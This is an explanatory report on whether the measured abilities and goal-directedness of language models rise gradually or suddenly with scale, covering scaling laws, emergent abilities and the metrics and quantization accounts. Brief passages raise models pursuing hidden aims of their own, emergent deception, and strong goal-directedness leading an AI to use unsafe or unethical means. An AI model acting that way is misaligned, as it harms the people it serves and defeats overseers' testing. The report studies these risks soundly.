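# Gradual and sudden change in the measured goal-directedness of AI models

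## What is being asked and the terms it needs

Goal-directedness is the extent to which a system uses its abilities and resources to pursue a goal. Researchers score AI models for it, or for something close to it such as success on long tasks, and then compare small models with large ones and partly trained models with fully trained ones. Some of the resulting curves climb steadily, while others stay near zero over a long range and then rise sharply. A dispute that began over abilities such as arithmetic affects how to read both shapes, because a sudden rise may result from how the models are scored, and a smooth curve may hide many sudden changes.

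An agent is a language model that works through a task by acting in steps. At one model size, an agent might fail nearly every hundred-step task, while at the next size up it completes most of them. The larger model may have gained an ability the smaller one lacked, such as the ability to keep working towards a goal. Or it may just make mistakes slightly less often, on a test that counts a task as complete only if all hundred steps are correct. If mistakes are independent and the agent never corrects them, an agent that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes about 5% of these tasks, and one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time finishes about 61%.

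The case is invented, but Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then sent one word per turn and asked for a running sum, so the task required no outside knowledge or planning. In two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. The larger ones still kept the sum correct for many more turns, although even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The arithmetic above is a simplification, because the slip rate was not constant. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, accuracy on later turns got worse. The experiment doesn't show whether a larger model does anything new or does the same thing more reliably.

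### Loss and scaling laws

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it better predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the average penalty for wrong predictions. The usual penalty is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gave it 0.9. Any small change in this probability changes the loss slightly, so the loss is a continuous score.

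Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion (leaving out those that encode vocabulary and position) and found that the loss falls along a power law. With ample data and long training, their fit is

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10^13. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, and a tenfold increase takes off about 16%. They fitted similar laws for the amount of training data and of computation, with some trends running over more than seven orders of magnitude. This is why people describe progress in language models as smooth and forecastable: fit the line on cheap models, then read off the expensive one.

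The loss can't fall to zero, because natural text is partly unpredictable, so later formulations add a floor. In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, the loss above that floor shrinks as a power of scale. It treats the law as a local empirical model, since the slope differs between experimental regimes. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it is still unclear why cross-entropy should follow a power law at all.

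More importantly for this report, the loss is an average over a huge variety of tokens. Kaplan and colleagues compared it with the growth of an economy, whose smooth total doesn't show which technologies produced it, and warned that smooth improvement in loss could hide qualitative changes in what models can do.

### Emergent abilities

Two years later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) named and defined such changes in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Performance stays near random guessing up to some threshold of scale, then rises well above chance. A standard example is three-digit addition in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model family. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give the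 accuracies as 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, identified two properties in the definition. Sharpness means that the ability goes from absent to present almost at once. Unpredictability means that it does so at a scale nobody foresaw. The two usually occur together, but a sharp change can be predictable, because predictability depends on what the forecaster had measured as well as on the shape of the curve. In the invented case, the climb from 5% to 61% is steep, but anyone who knew how the rate of slips was falling could have predicted it.

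Wei and colleagues report that GPT-3, at 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a model can pick out the intended meaning of a word. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same general architecture, then scored above chance at 540 billion parameters. Flat performance as models grow is therefore weak evidence that even larger models will lack an ability.

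The size threshold for an ability also differs between model families. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance where GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. Better data may be part of the reason. A statement that some ability "appears at 100 billion parameters" therefore holds at most for one family of models and one way of training them. Partly for this reason, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) defines emergence by loss instead of size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes its definition: an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

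The 2022 definition is still the usual one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats it but reports that others contest the suddenness. The original paper already contained a reason for doubt, because Wei and colleagues found that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss improved at small scales where the task scores had not yet moved. They concluded that the scores could mask progress, but that this did not explain why the scores eventually jumped or let anyone predict the scale at which they would.

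### Three curves

Much of the confusion about sudden change comes from treating three kinds of curve as one. The charts in the 2022 paper show scores across models of different sizes. Each point is a separate model, with no measurements in between. The GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could query had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the largest was about 26 times the size of the next largest. A gradual rise between those two sizes would look like a sudden jump. Chance also affects the scores, because each point usually comes from a single training run, and another run from a different random starting point (a different seed) might have scored differently.

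Researchers can also compare scores across the checkpoints of one training run, which are copies of the network that developers save as training proceeds. Testing them in order shows how a single network's score changes. The 2024 work on loss followed models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters in this way. On MMLU, an exam-style test in 57 subjects, scores stayed near chance until the training loss fell below a certain value, then improved. Neighbouring points on such a curve differ in little except the amount of training, so a jump here is better evidence that something changed in the network, although the score still measures only its outputs.

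The remaining kind of curve plots a measurement of what happens inside the network. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites induction heads, components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Other researchers found that these form in a discrete transition during training. The closest equivalent for goals comes from Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026). In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, they had GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, steer through a grid to a goal square, and trained probes on its activations. Activations are the numbers a network computes while processing an input, and a probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from them. The probes recovered a coarse map of the agent's and the goal's positions, along with several planned moves. This result covers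 one finished model, so it gives only a single point, and a curve would need the same probes on many checkpoints or model sizes.

A jump in one of these curves does not imply a jump in another. A component may form abruptly inside the network while a broad exam score barely changes, because the score depends on many components. An exam score may also jump without any abrupt change inside the network, when several slowly improving components all become good enough. A gap in score between the 6.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter models does not show whether the larger one changed suddenly during its own training. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell go further, arguing that no accuracy curve, smooth or abrupt, can settle whether an ability is emergent, because that requires identifying a mechanism inside the network. Berti and colleagues adopt this argument. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small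 Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also calls for continuous, internal measurements, arguing that an S-shaped score curve does not establish a phase transition.

In this report, a "transition" is a change in what a model computes or does that is fast compared with the change before and after it, whatever score one uses. An abrupt change in behaviour counts if it meets this condition. One can accept the need for internal evidence without making it part of the definition.

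### Goal-directedness, ability and goals

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Its test world contains blocks of unknown height. An agent can measure a block as often as it likes, and because each reading is noisy, averaging several gives a better estimate. Most of the models estimated heights reasonably well when that was the whole task. When measuring was only the first stage of building a tower, they often took too few readings and did much worse. Under the paper's definition, this failure to fully use an ability they had is a lack of goal-directedness.

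An agent can therefore be fully goal-directed and still do badly at a task. An agent that measures badly will build a poor tower, but it is fully goal-directed if it does as well as its measuring allows. A very able agent can also succeed at an easy task while using only some of its abilities. Much of the earlier work on AI equated goal-directedness with task performance. Everitt and colleagues object that performance arguably reveals more about ability than about goal-directedness. Arghal and colleagues describe the same problem as confounding, because an observer who sees an agent fail consistently cannot tell whether it lacked the skill or the goal.

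A high degree of goal-directedness also does not show which goals a model has of its own, if any, because the definition concerns a goal supplied by the instructions. A model might pursue whatever task a user sets with great persistence and have no standing aim beyond that. It might also have an aim of its own and perform the assigned task because doing so serves that aim, a possibility that Arghal and colleagues raise as a limit on purely behavioural tests. Goals can be hard to attribute even in a toy setting. When the researchers put a useless key in the grid, their agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves went towards it. It seems too strong to say that the agent had a goal of getting keys, but its errors had a direction, so they seem to be more than noise.

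These terms distinguish three possible reasons why the larger version of the agent with the hundred-step tasks would have a higher success rate. It may be less likely to make a mistake on each step, which is a gain in ability. It may check its work or retry where the smaller version was equally able to do so but gave up, which is a gain in goal-directedness. Or training may have given it a new aim that happens to favour finishing.

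### The two accounts, and why it matters which is right

According to the metrics account, which Schaeffer and colleagues defend, model outputs improve gradually with scale, and the jump comes from a score that rises nonlinearly as outputs improve or gives credit only above a cutoff. Scoring the same outputs continuously, on enough test items, should remove the jump.

In the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, a network learns indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, each of which is either learned or not. The average loss falls smoothly because there are very many quanta and learning each one lowers the loss by a small amount.

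Both accounts can be true at once, since one concerns jumps in task scores and the other concerns smoothness in an average. They differ on what to expect when researchers track a single skill with a continuous score. Under the account from metrics, we would expect a gradual curve, while the quantization model allows for a step. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites recent work in which splitting the loss by groups of examples revealed breakthroughs that the mean had hidden, so the question is far from settled even for ordinary abilities.

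The stakes are higher for goals, because testers can only examine models that exist. Suppose they test a checkpoint halfway through training and find that the model drops a task at the first obstacle. That result roughly bounds the persistence of the next checkpoint, and of the next similar model, if persistence grows gradually, but it may have almost no bearing on either if persistence forms in a sudden transition. Among the risks that could emerge with scale, Wei and colleagues listed behaviours that might exist only in future models, such as inadvertent deception. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), by two of the same authors, left open whether such risks would appear. Everitt and colleagues add a reason to watch goal-directedness in particular: too much of it is a precondition for an AI system to use unsafe or unethical means in pursuit of a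 longer-term goal.

The practical advice also depends on the cause of the jumps. If they come from the scores, a finer score on the earlier model would have given warning, and the money should go into better tests. If some of them are transitions, even a very good test of the earlier model could find no sign of the coming jump, and testers would need to check more often during training and look inside the network.

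## How a score can make gradual improvement look sudden

The metrics account rests on a short derivation by Schaeffer and colleagues (2023). They showed how a loss that falls smoothly as models grow can produce a task score that stays near zero and then rises sharply, without assuming any sudden change in the models. Wei and colleagues had suggested a year earlier that scoring long answers by exact match might make small, compounding gains look like emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues expressed this idea in formulas and tested them.

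### From a smooth loss to a jump

Take a family of models that differ only in size, and suppose that the loss per token on some task falls as a power law:

loss(N) = (c / N)^a

N is again the number of parameters, and c and a are positive constants. The power law is only an illustration, and other smooth declines would serve. Undoing the logarithm in the cross-entropy gives the chance of getting a token right:

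p(N) = exp(−loss(N))

Now suppose the correct answer is L tokens long, and the scorer gives credit only if every token is right. If the model's errors are independent of each other, its chance of getting credit is

exact match ≈ p(N)^L

Schaeffer and colleagues compare this with token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. On average it is roughly the length of the answer times the error rate:

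edit distance ≈ L × (1 − p(N))

The true figure is slightly higher, because a model can also write too many tokens or too few. For an answer of five tokens, the two scores come out as follows:

| Chance of getting a token right | Exact match | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 4 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

When per-token accuracy rises from 20% to 50%, exact match hardly changes. When it rises from 80% to 95%, a gain half as large, exact match rises by 44 points. One extra percentage point of per-token accuracy raises exact match by about 0.3 points at 50% and about 4 points at 95%. At either level, it reduces the expected number of errors by 0.05, which is why edit distance improves steadily while exact match jumps.

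Putting the power law into the formula for exact match gives exp(−L × (c / N)^a). On a chart with a logarithmic size axis, a longer answer moves the whole curve to the right, as a larger c would, without making it steeper. The steepness depends on a. GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition fit the formula with a at about 0.9, whatever the length of the answer. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 for text in general, a tenfold increase in model size could raise exact match by at most about 6 points, which is too little to look like a jump. The loss on addition must therefore have fallen far faster than the average loss, by about 87% for each tenfold increase in size. The derivation explains how a smooth decline in a task's loss can look like a jump, but only if that decline is steep. It doesn't explain why the loss on one task should fall so much faster than the average.

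Like exact match, a score that applies a cutoff to each answer can make gradual improvement look sudden. Multiple Choice Grade, a common score in BIG-Bench, gives 1 if the model puts the most probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise. On a question with two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 49% to 51% raises the score from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared gap between 1 and that probability, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. The score on a whole test will still rise gradually if models pass the cutoff on different questions at different sizes, but it will jump if they pass it on many questions at about the same size.

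### Too few test items and too few large models

A jump can also come from using too few test items. A test with n items, each scored right or wrong, has a resolution of 1/n, meaning that it cannot show a smaller difference in score. Schaeffer and colleagues explain this with a coin. After one toss, the estimated chance of heads can only be 0 or 1, and after two it can also be one half.

In the table above, a model with 20% accuracy per token completes about one five-token answer in 3,000. On a test of 100 questions, it has a 97% chance of scoring zero, the same score as a model that can't do the task at all. The chart then shows a flat line at zero while accuracy per token slowly rises. Edit distance has much less of this problem, because it uses all 500 tokens in the same test and the error rate per token is far from zero.

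One remedy is to give the model more attempts at each question, as Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) did in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until one or two are correct, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts, and divides the number of correct answers by the number of attempts to estimate the success rate. They trained models of 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. The small models had success rates of around one in 100,000, and the rates rose steadily with model size. One of the tasks was Emoji Movie, a BIG-Bench task that researchers often cite as emergent. On this task and two others, the logarithm of −log(success rate) fell in nearly a straight line against the logarithm of model size, as the exact-match formula predicts.

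This let them predict, from models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, that the 2.4-billion-parameter model would succeed in 5.987% of attempts at problems from HumanEval, a programming test. The measured rate was 5.990%, which made this the most accurate of four forecasts. For Emoji Movie, the same method predicted 0.31%, and the measured rate was 0.26%. An ordinary test would have shown almost nothing at these rates. The method doesn't work on multiple-choice questions, where guessing succeeds 25% of the time and hides small gains.

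Hu and colleagues also found tasks where success rose faster than the formula allows. They tested models on eight BIG-Bench tasks that give deliberately odd pairs of inputs and outputs and ask the model to continue the pattern. On five of them, growth sped up as the models got larger. Hu and colleagues give a proof that a requirement to get several steps right can't cause this. If each step improves according to the formula, but at its own rate, the slowest step eventually limits success on the whole task, and growth slows down. They suggest instead that a model may have several internal mechanisms for the same task, and that a faster-improving one takes over at larger sizes. A curve based on that idea fitted better, though they call their check of it superficial.

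The last cause Schaeffer and colleagues name is a shortage of large models. For example, the two largest GPT-3 models they could query were far apart in size. On the curve that fits three-digit addition, exact-match accuracy climbs from about 1% to 80% between those two sizes.

Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper, answered this point in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a post on his site. He accepted that accuracy might well rise smoothly if someone trained models at every size. But he argued that performance would still be flat below some size and rise above it, and that nobody could predict the rise by extending the flat part. He also rejected the idea that logarithmic axes create the effect, because the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters remained when he replotted one of the 2022 charts on a linear axis.

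### Three tests of the account

Schaeffer and colleagues first had the GPT-3 models multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When they scored the outputs by exact match, performance jumped on problems with four- or five-digit answers. The same outputs showed steady improvement when scored by edit distance. The researchers then added more test questions and scored by exact match again. All four models, including the smallest, scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as expected from the formula.

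The retest is the stronger result because it doesn't depend on switching to a more forgiving score. The edit-distance curve looks smooth, but it includes only four models, so there could still be a fast change between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters.

For other model families, they had to work from published BIG-Bench results. If jumps come from the models, a model family that jumps on a task should do so under any reasonable score. If they come from the scores, jumps should cluster under a few of them. To find candidates, the researchers used an emergence score that the makers of BIG-Bench had devised. With results y_1, y_2 and so on, in order of model size, it is

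emergence score = ± (highest y − lowest y) / √(median of (y_i − y_(i−1))²)

The emergence score divides the total change in results by the size of a typical step from one model to the next. It is positive if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst result. Five models that score 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 get an emergence score of 4, while five that score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 80 get 79. BIG-Bench calls this measure breakthroughness. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes a companion measure called linearity, which calculates the typical step from the mean of the squared steps instead of the median. The steady series also gets 4 on linearity, but the series with the jump gets about 2.

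The emergence score is a crude filter. It accounts for the order of the models but not the distance between their sizes, so a large gap between model sizes in a family can inflate it. When the typical change from one model to the next is close to zero, even a tiny rise at the end produces a very large score. Schaeffer and colleagues treat a high score as only suggesting emergence.

Of the 39 preferred scores in BIG-Bench, at most 5 showed possible emergence on any task. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei annotated by hand, jumps appeared under only 4 of the 39, and two of these, Multiple Choice Grade and exact string match, accounted for more than 92% of cases. That percentage should be compared with the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use these two scores. If most tasks use one of them, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause.

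A more direct check used LaMDA, whose outputs were available. On tasks where LaMDA's performance jumped under Multiple Choice Grade, the jump disappeared under the Brier score. Some of the published jumps may also be due to chance, because at least 220 tasks, about 40 scores and about ten model families give some 88,000 combinations in which a jump could appear.

In 2022, Wei and colleagues presented evidence against the idea that the choice of score causes the jumps. They plotted three BIG-Bench tasks under every score the benchmark offered, including BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which give partial credit for text that resembles the correct answer, and the jumps remained. But a score that gives partial credit can still change abruptly. BLEU counts the runs of one to four words that an answer shares with a reference text and takes a geometric mean, so the result is zero if no run of four words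 matches. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a perfect three-word answer therefore scores 0. In their simulations of BLEU and one form of ROUGE, a small change in the error rate per token led to a large change in the score. These findings weaken the 2022 evidence without fully answering it, since Schaeffer and colleagues ran no such simulation for BLEURT.

For their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create jumps deliberately. They chose image tasks because, as far as they knew, nobody had reported abrupt changes of ability in vision models. One family of small networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and its average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then counted only the images whose error was below a cutoff, and with a suitable cutoff the networks seemed to suddenly gain the ability to reconstruct images. They got similar curves from networks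 that classify handwritten characters and digits by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly. These experiments show that the choice of score alone can produce a jump. They don't show whether it did so in any particular language model, for which the relevant evidence is the arithmetic and LaMDA results.

### How well the derivation holds up

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent and that the error rate per token is not constant. Errors often cluster, because one missed carry can spoil several digits of a sum. Suppose a model gets 80% of tokens right in five-token answers. With independent errors, 33% of its answers are fully correct. If every answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong, 80% are fully correct, so exact-match accuracy equals per-token accuracy and the score does not make gradual improvement look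 sudden. The formula therefore overstates how much of a jump the score can create when errors cluster. The approximation seems tolerable for short sums, given how GPT-3's accuracy fell with length. It is riskier for long tasks in which one mistake makes the next more likely, as Sinha and colleagues found with their running sums.

### Whether anyone could have predicted the jump

A smooth score is easier to find after a jump than before it. In an explainer on emergent abilities, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology notes that researchers developed the alternative scores only once they knew about the jumps, which leaves open whether such scores could give advance warning. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objects that the 2023 paper doesn't explain how to tell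 which scores will jump, or when. In that sense, she considers the abilities still unpredictable.

According to Wei, a convincing demonstration would take the loss and accuracy of several small models, extrapolate the loss to a large one, and convert that loss into an exact-match score. At the time, he had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could do this.

There is more evidence now, and it is mixed. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted accuracy directly from training compute, C:

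−log(accuracy) = A / C^α

A and α are constants for each benchmark. The formula is the same as the exact-match one, with compute in place of model size. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores zero. They fitted the formula to smaller training runs and predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

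However, they fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The dispute over emergence is about whether later improvement can be predicted from models that still score near chance, so the excluded runs are the ones that matter. The result supports the shape of the curve after scores begin to rise, but it doesn't show that anyone can forecast where the rise begins.

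Krajewski and colleagues also tried the two-step method that Wei had described, which predicts loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. Its errors were about three times as large, apparently because the second step amplified errors from the first. Schaeffer and colleagues had advised that continuous scores are probably better for forecasting. That was not true here, but it may still be true for models near chance, where accuracy gives little information.

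Performance on many tasks doesn't follow a simple curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance jumped, got worse with scale, rose and fell, or showed mostly noise or no trend. The setup also mattered. Performance on a test of common-sense questions followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in another.

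*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a network, rather than fitting a single formula, to predict a model's future accuracy from its past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a method based on S-shaped curves. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), predicting the loss on a task, which is a smoother score, avoids the brittleness of accuracy but doesn't settle whether that loss tracks the performance people care about.

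### When the outcome is all or nothing

Wei's main objection was that people often want an exact match. If someone asks a chatbot for 15 + 23, they want 38. He granted that 37 may be closer than −2.591, but saw little use in partial credit and thought any way of awarding it would be arbitrary. Edit distance is somewhat arbitrary. If the correct answer is 378, then 376 and 978 get the same score because each has one wrong digit, although one is off by 2 and the other by 600.

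CSET likewise argues that a model that can almost do a task is often not much more useful than one that can't do it at all. In such cases, a jump in the thresholded score is a real jump in consequences. Someone who needs five correct digits in a row gets them 3% of the time from one model in the table and 77% of the time from another, and it doesn't matter to them that the error rate fell gradually. This is compatible with the metrics account, which concerns the model's outputs and not their value to a user. But calling the jump a mirage can mislead anyone judging a system's benefits or risks. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best score depends on what people want, but know of no study on whether human judgement has thresholds of this kind.

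The computer scientist Boaz Barak combined the two views in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, on the blog Windows on Theory. In his example, an athlete in training jumps a little higher every week, but the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply once the jumps approach that height. Anyone who measures the height of the jumps can predict the success.

Barak didn't think that all emergent abilities were a mirage. He argued that for many real tasks, nobody knows what to measure. Long chains of reasoning, like many tasks that AI agents carry out, succeed only if every step does. Before any model has solved such a task, researchers may not know how to break it into steps that improve predictably. They could then forecast a model's loss precisely and still not know which new tasks it would solve with ten times the compute.

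CSET gives an example where this matters for safety. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, tested whether a language model helped people plan biological attacks. Groups of people, some with access to the model, spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans, and the model apparently didn't help. A smooth score that predicted the scale at which a future model would help might exist, but CSET expects that developing one would not be straightforward.

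Schaeffer and colleagues claimed less than some readers took from their paper. CSET reports that the science committee of the US House of Representatives described the 2022 findings as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that they were not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some of the reported ones appear to be mirages. They also allowed that some abilities might appear abruptly. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that some jumps remain even in one-step tasks or under continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* reports such a case on MMLU, where the turning point remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the Brier score.

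## How an average can hide sudden learning

The metrics account describes how a score can make gradual improvement look like a jump, but an average can also make sudden changes look gradual. When people in a town switch off their lamps at night, each lamp goes dark instantly, but the town's power use falls smoothly because people go to bed at different times. In the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, a neural network's loss falls smoothly for much the same reason.

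### From separate skills to a smooth curve

The quantization model rests on three hypotheses. The first is that a problem such as predicting text breaks down into quanta, which a network either has or lacks. Completing "2534 + 7261 =" takes arithmetic, for example, and following a conversation between two physicists takes some physics. The second is that some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and that a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. A larger network therefore has all the quanta of a smaller one plus some more, so performance depends only on how many a network has learned. The third is that how often each quantum is needed for prediction follows a power law like Zipf's law for words, with a few needed constantly and most very rarely.

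Number the quanta from the most used to the least used. The chance that a random prediction uses quantum k is then

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive constant, and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the simplest version, each prediction depends on a single quantum. The average loss on such predictions is b if the network lacks the quantum and a, a smaller number, if it has it. A network with the first n quanta therefore has a mean loss of

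L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

because the loss is higher by b − a on every prediction that needs a missing quantum. Replacing the sum with an integral gives

L_n ≈ a + (b − a) × n^−α / (α × ζ(α+1))

The gap between the loss and its floor a shrinks as n to the power −α, even though the network learned every quantum in a single step. Michaud and colleagues also let a and b vary between quanta, and still found exact or nearly exact power laws under a range of assumptions.

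In this example, α = 0.4, so ζ(1.4) is about 3.1. The last column of the table shows how much of b − a the network has yet to gain on an average prediction.

| Quanta learned | Share of predictions that use the latest one | Gain still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 68% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 31% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.002% | 5% |

Learning the 100th quantum lowers the mean loss by about 0.05% of b − a, when about 13% of b − a is still left to remove. That is one part in 250 of what remains, too small to notice on a chart. But on the predictions that need this quantum, the loss drops all the way from b to a. Only the first few quanta are needed often enough to leave a visible step in the mean.

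To derive scaling laws from quanta, Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters. The number of quanta learned then grows in proportion to the number of parameters, N, and the excess loss falls as N^−α. For data, they assume that a network needs a fixed number of examples of a quantum to learn it. Rarer quanta therefore require more training data, so the number learned grows only as D^(1/(α+1)), where D is the number of training examples, and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). With α = 0.4, the exponents are 0.4 for size and about 0.29 for data.

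The theory also allows for both sudden and gradual improvement in BIG-Bench task scores. A score should jump if the task depends on one quantum or on several learned close together, and should rise steadily if the quanta it needs are learned far apart. In principle, one could forecast when a skill will appear by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. But the theory doesn't specify which abilities are single quanta, so it leaves open whether goal-directedness would be one quantum, many, or none.

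### A dataset built to fit the theory

To check that real networks can behave like this, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset that satisfies the hypotheses. Each input contains 100 random bits and a marker for one of 500 subtasks. For each subtask, the researchers picked three of the 100 positions, and the correct answer is whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. The network has to learn the positions from examples. The frequencies of the subtasks follow the power law above, with α = 0.4.

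The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons and were trained on between 10,000 and 5 million examples. The mean loss fell roughly as a power law in network size, data and training time. On each subtask, however, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped, generally earlier for the more frequent subtasks. The results for network size were noisier than those for data, possibly because the random starting point affected which subtasks a network learned.

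The experiment shows that abrupt learning can add up to a power law, though the researchers supplied both the power law and the separate skills. Their task would also produce a sudden drop in loss even if the network searched for the positions gradually. A network that has identified two of the three positions still can't do better than guessing, because the remaining bit reverses the answer half the time.

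*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* later measured how strongly averaging smooths the curve, using a network that learned 64 easier parity tasks with two positions each. The fall in the weighted mean loss was 22.6 times as broad as the fall on the median task. The network again tended to learn frequent tasks first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between a task's frequency and when the network learned it. Two more runs from new seeds gave −0.77 and −0.71.

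### Single tokens in the Pythia models

English is a harder test than data designed to consist of 500 separate skills. Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI, in sizes from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (again not counting those that encode vocabulary). They recorded each model's loss on about 10 million individual tokens. As model size increased, the mean loss fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.083, close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found. The largest model didn't fit the power law, and they left it out when measuring the exponent.

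The losses on single tokens were far less regular. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size and hardly changed otherwise, while on most it improved at several sizes. Borrowing terms from genetics, Michaud and colleagues call a token monogenic if predicting it depends on a single quantum, much as cystic fibrosis depends on a single gene, and polygenic if several quanta each reduce the loss. They see this as a spectrum, with most tokens towards the polygenic end.

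If an abrupt curve counts as monogenic and a gradual one as polygenic, no curve for a single token can be evidence against the hypothesis, at least until someone identifies the quanta by other means. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that the labels assume discrete quanta, and that these may not exist.

The distribution of losses doesn't show whether learning is sudden or gradual either. In the parity data, a subtask is either solved, with a loss near zero, or unsolved, with a high loss. The Pythia losses do not fall into two such groups. Values near zero are the most common, but most of the mean comes from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, which the model gave a probability of between 3% and 0.1%. One would expect intermediate losses if most tokens are polygenic, but also if learning is gradual.

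An abrupt curve for one token could also be noise. With only one model per size, a few of the 10 million tokens will show a large drop by chance. Michaud and colleagues point out that averaging over several seeds at each size would be a better test.

### Looking for the quanta themselves

The researchers then tried to find quanta inside a trained model by comparing gradients. The gradient for a token lists how much the loss on that token would change if each parameter changed slightly. If the model relies on the same component for two tokens, their gradients should be similar. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped them into 400 clusters by gradient similarity.

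Many of the clusters made sense. One contained places where the next token continues a numerical sequence, even though the numbers differed. In most clusters, the next token was always the same, but the model usually had a common reason to predict it. Others showed no clear pattern. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) describes this as a practical weakness of the theory, since researchers can only discover quanta after the fact and often can't interpret them.

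The cluster sizes allowed a rough test of the power law. If the exponent for model size, α, is 0.083, a plot of cluster size against rank should have a slope of −1.08 on logarithmic axes. The measured slope between ranks 100 and 1,000 was −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so this is consistent with the prediction, but the test is weak. A slope of −1.24 corresponds to α = 0.24, at which ten times as many quanta would remove 42% of the excess loss, compared with 17% at α = 0.083. Clustering in a toy model with a lot of noise also produced similar-looking curves. The method assumes that every token is monogenic, which the researchers call "likely unrealistic".

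Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a network learns is discrete. Language models typically seem to improve gradually, and the researchers concede that one smooth process may explain this more simply than many hidden steps.

### Splitting the loss by example and by direction

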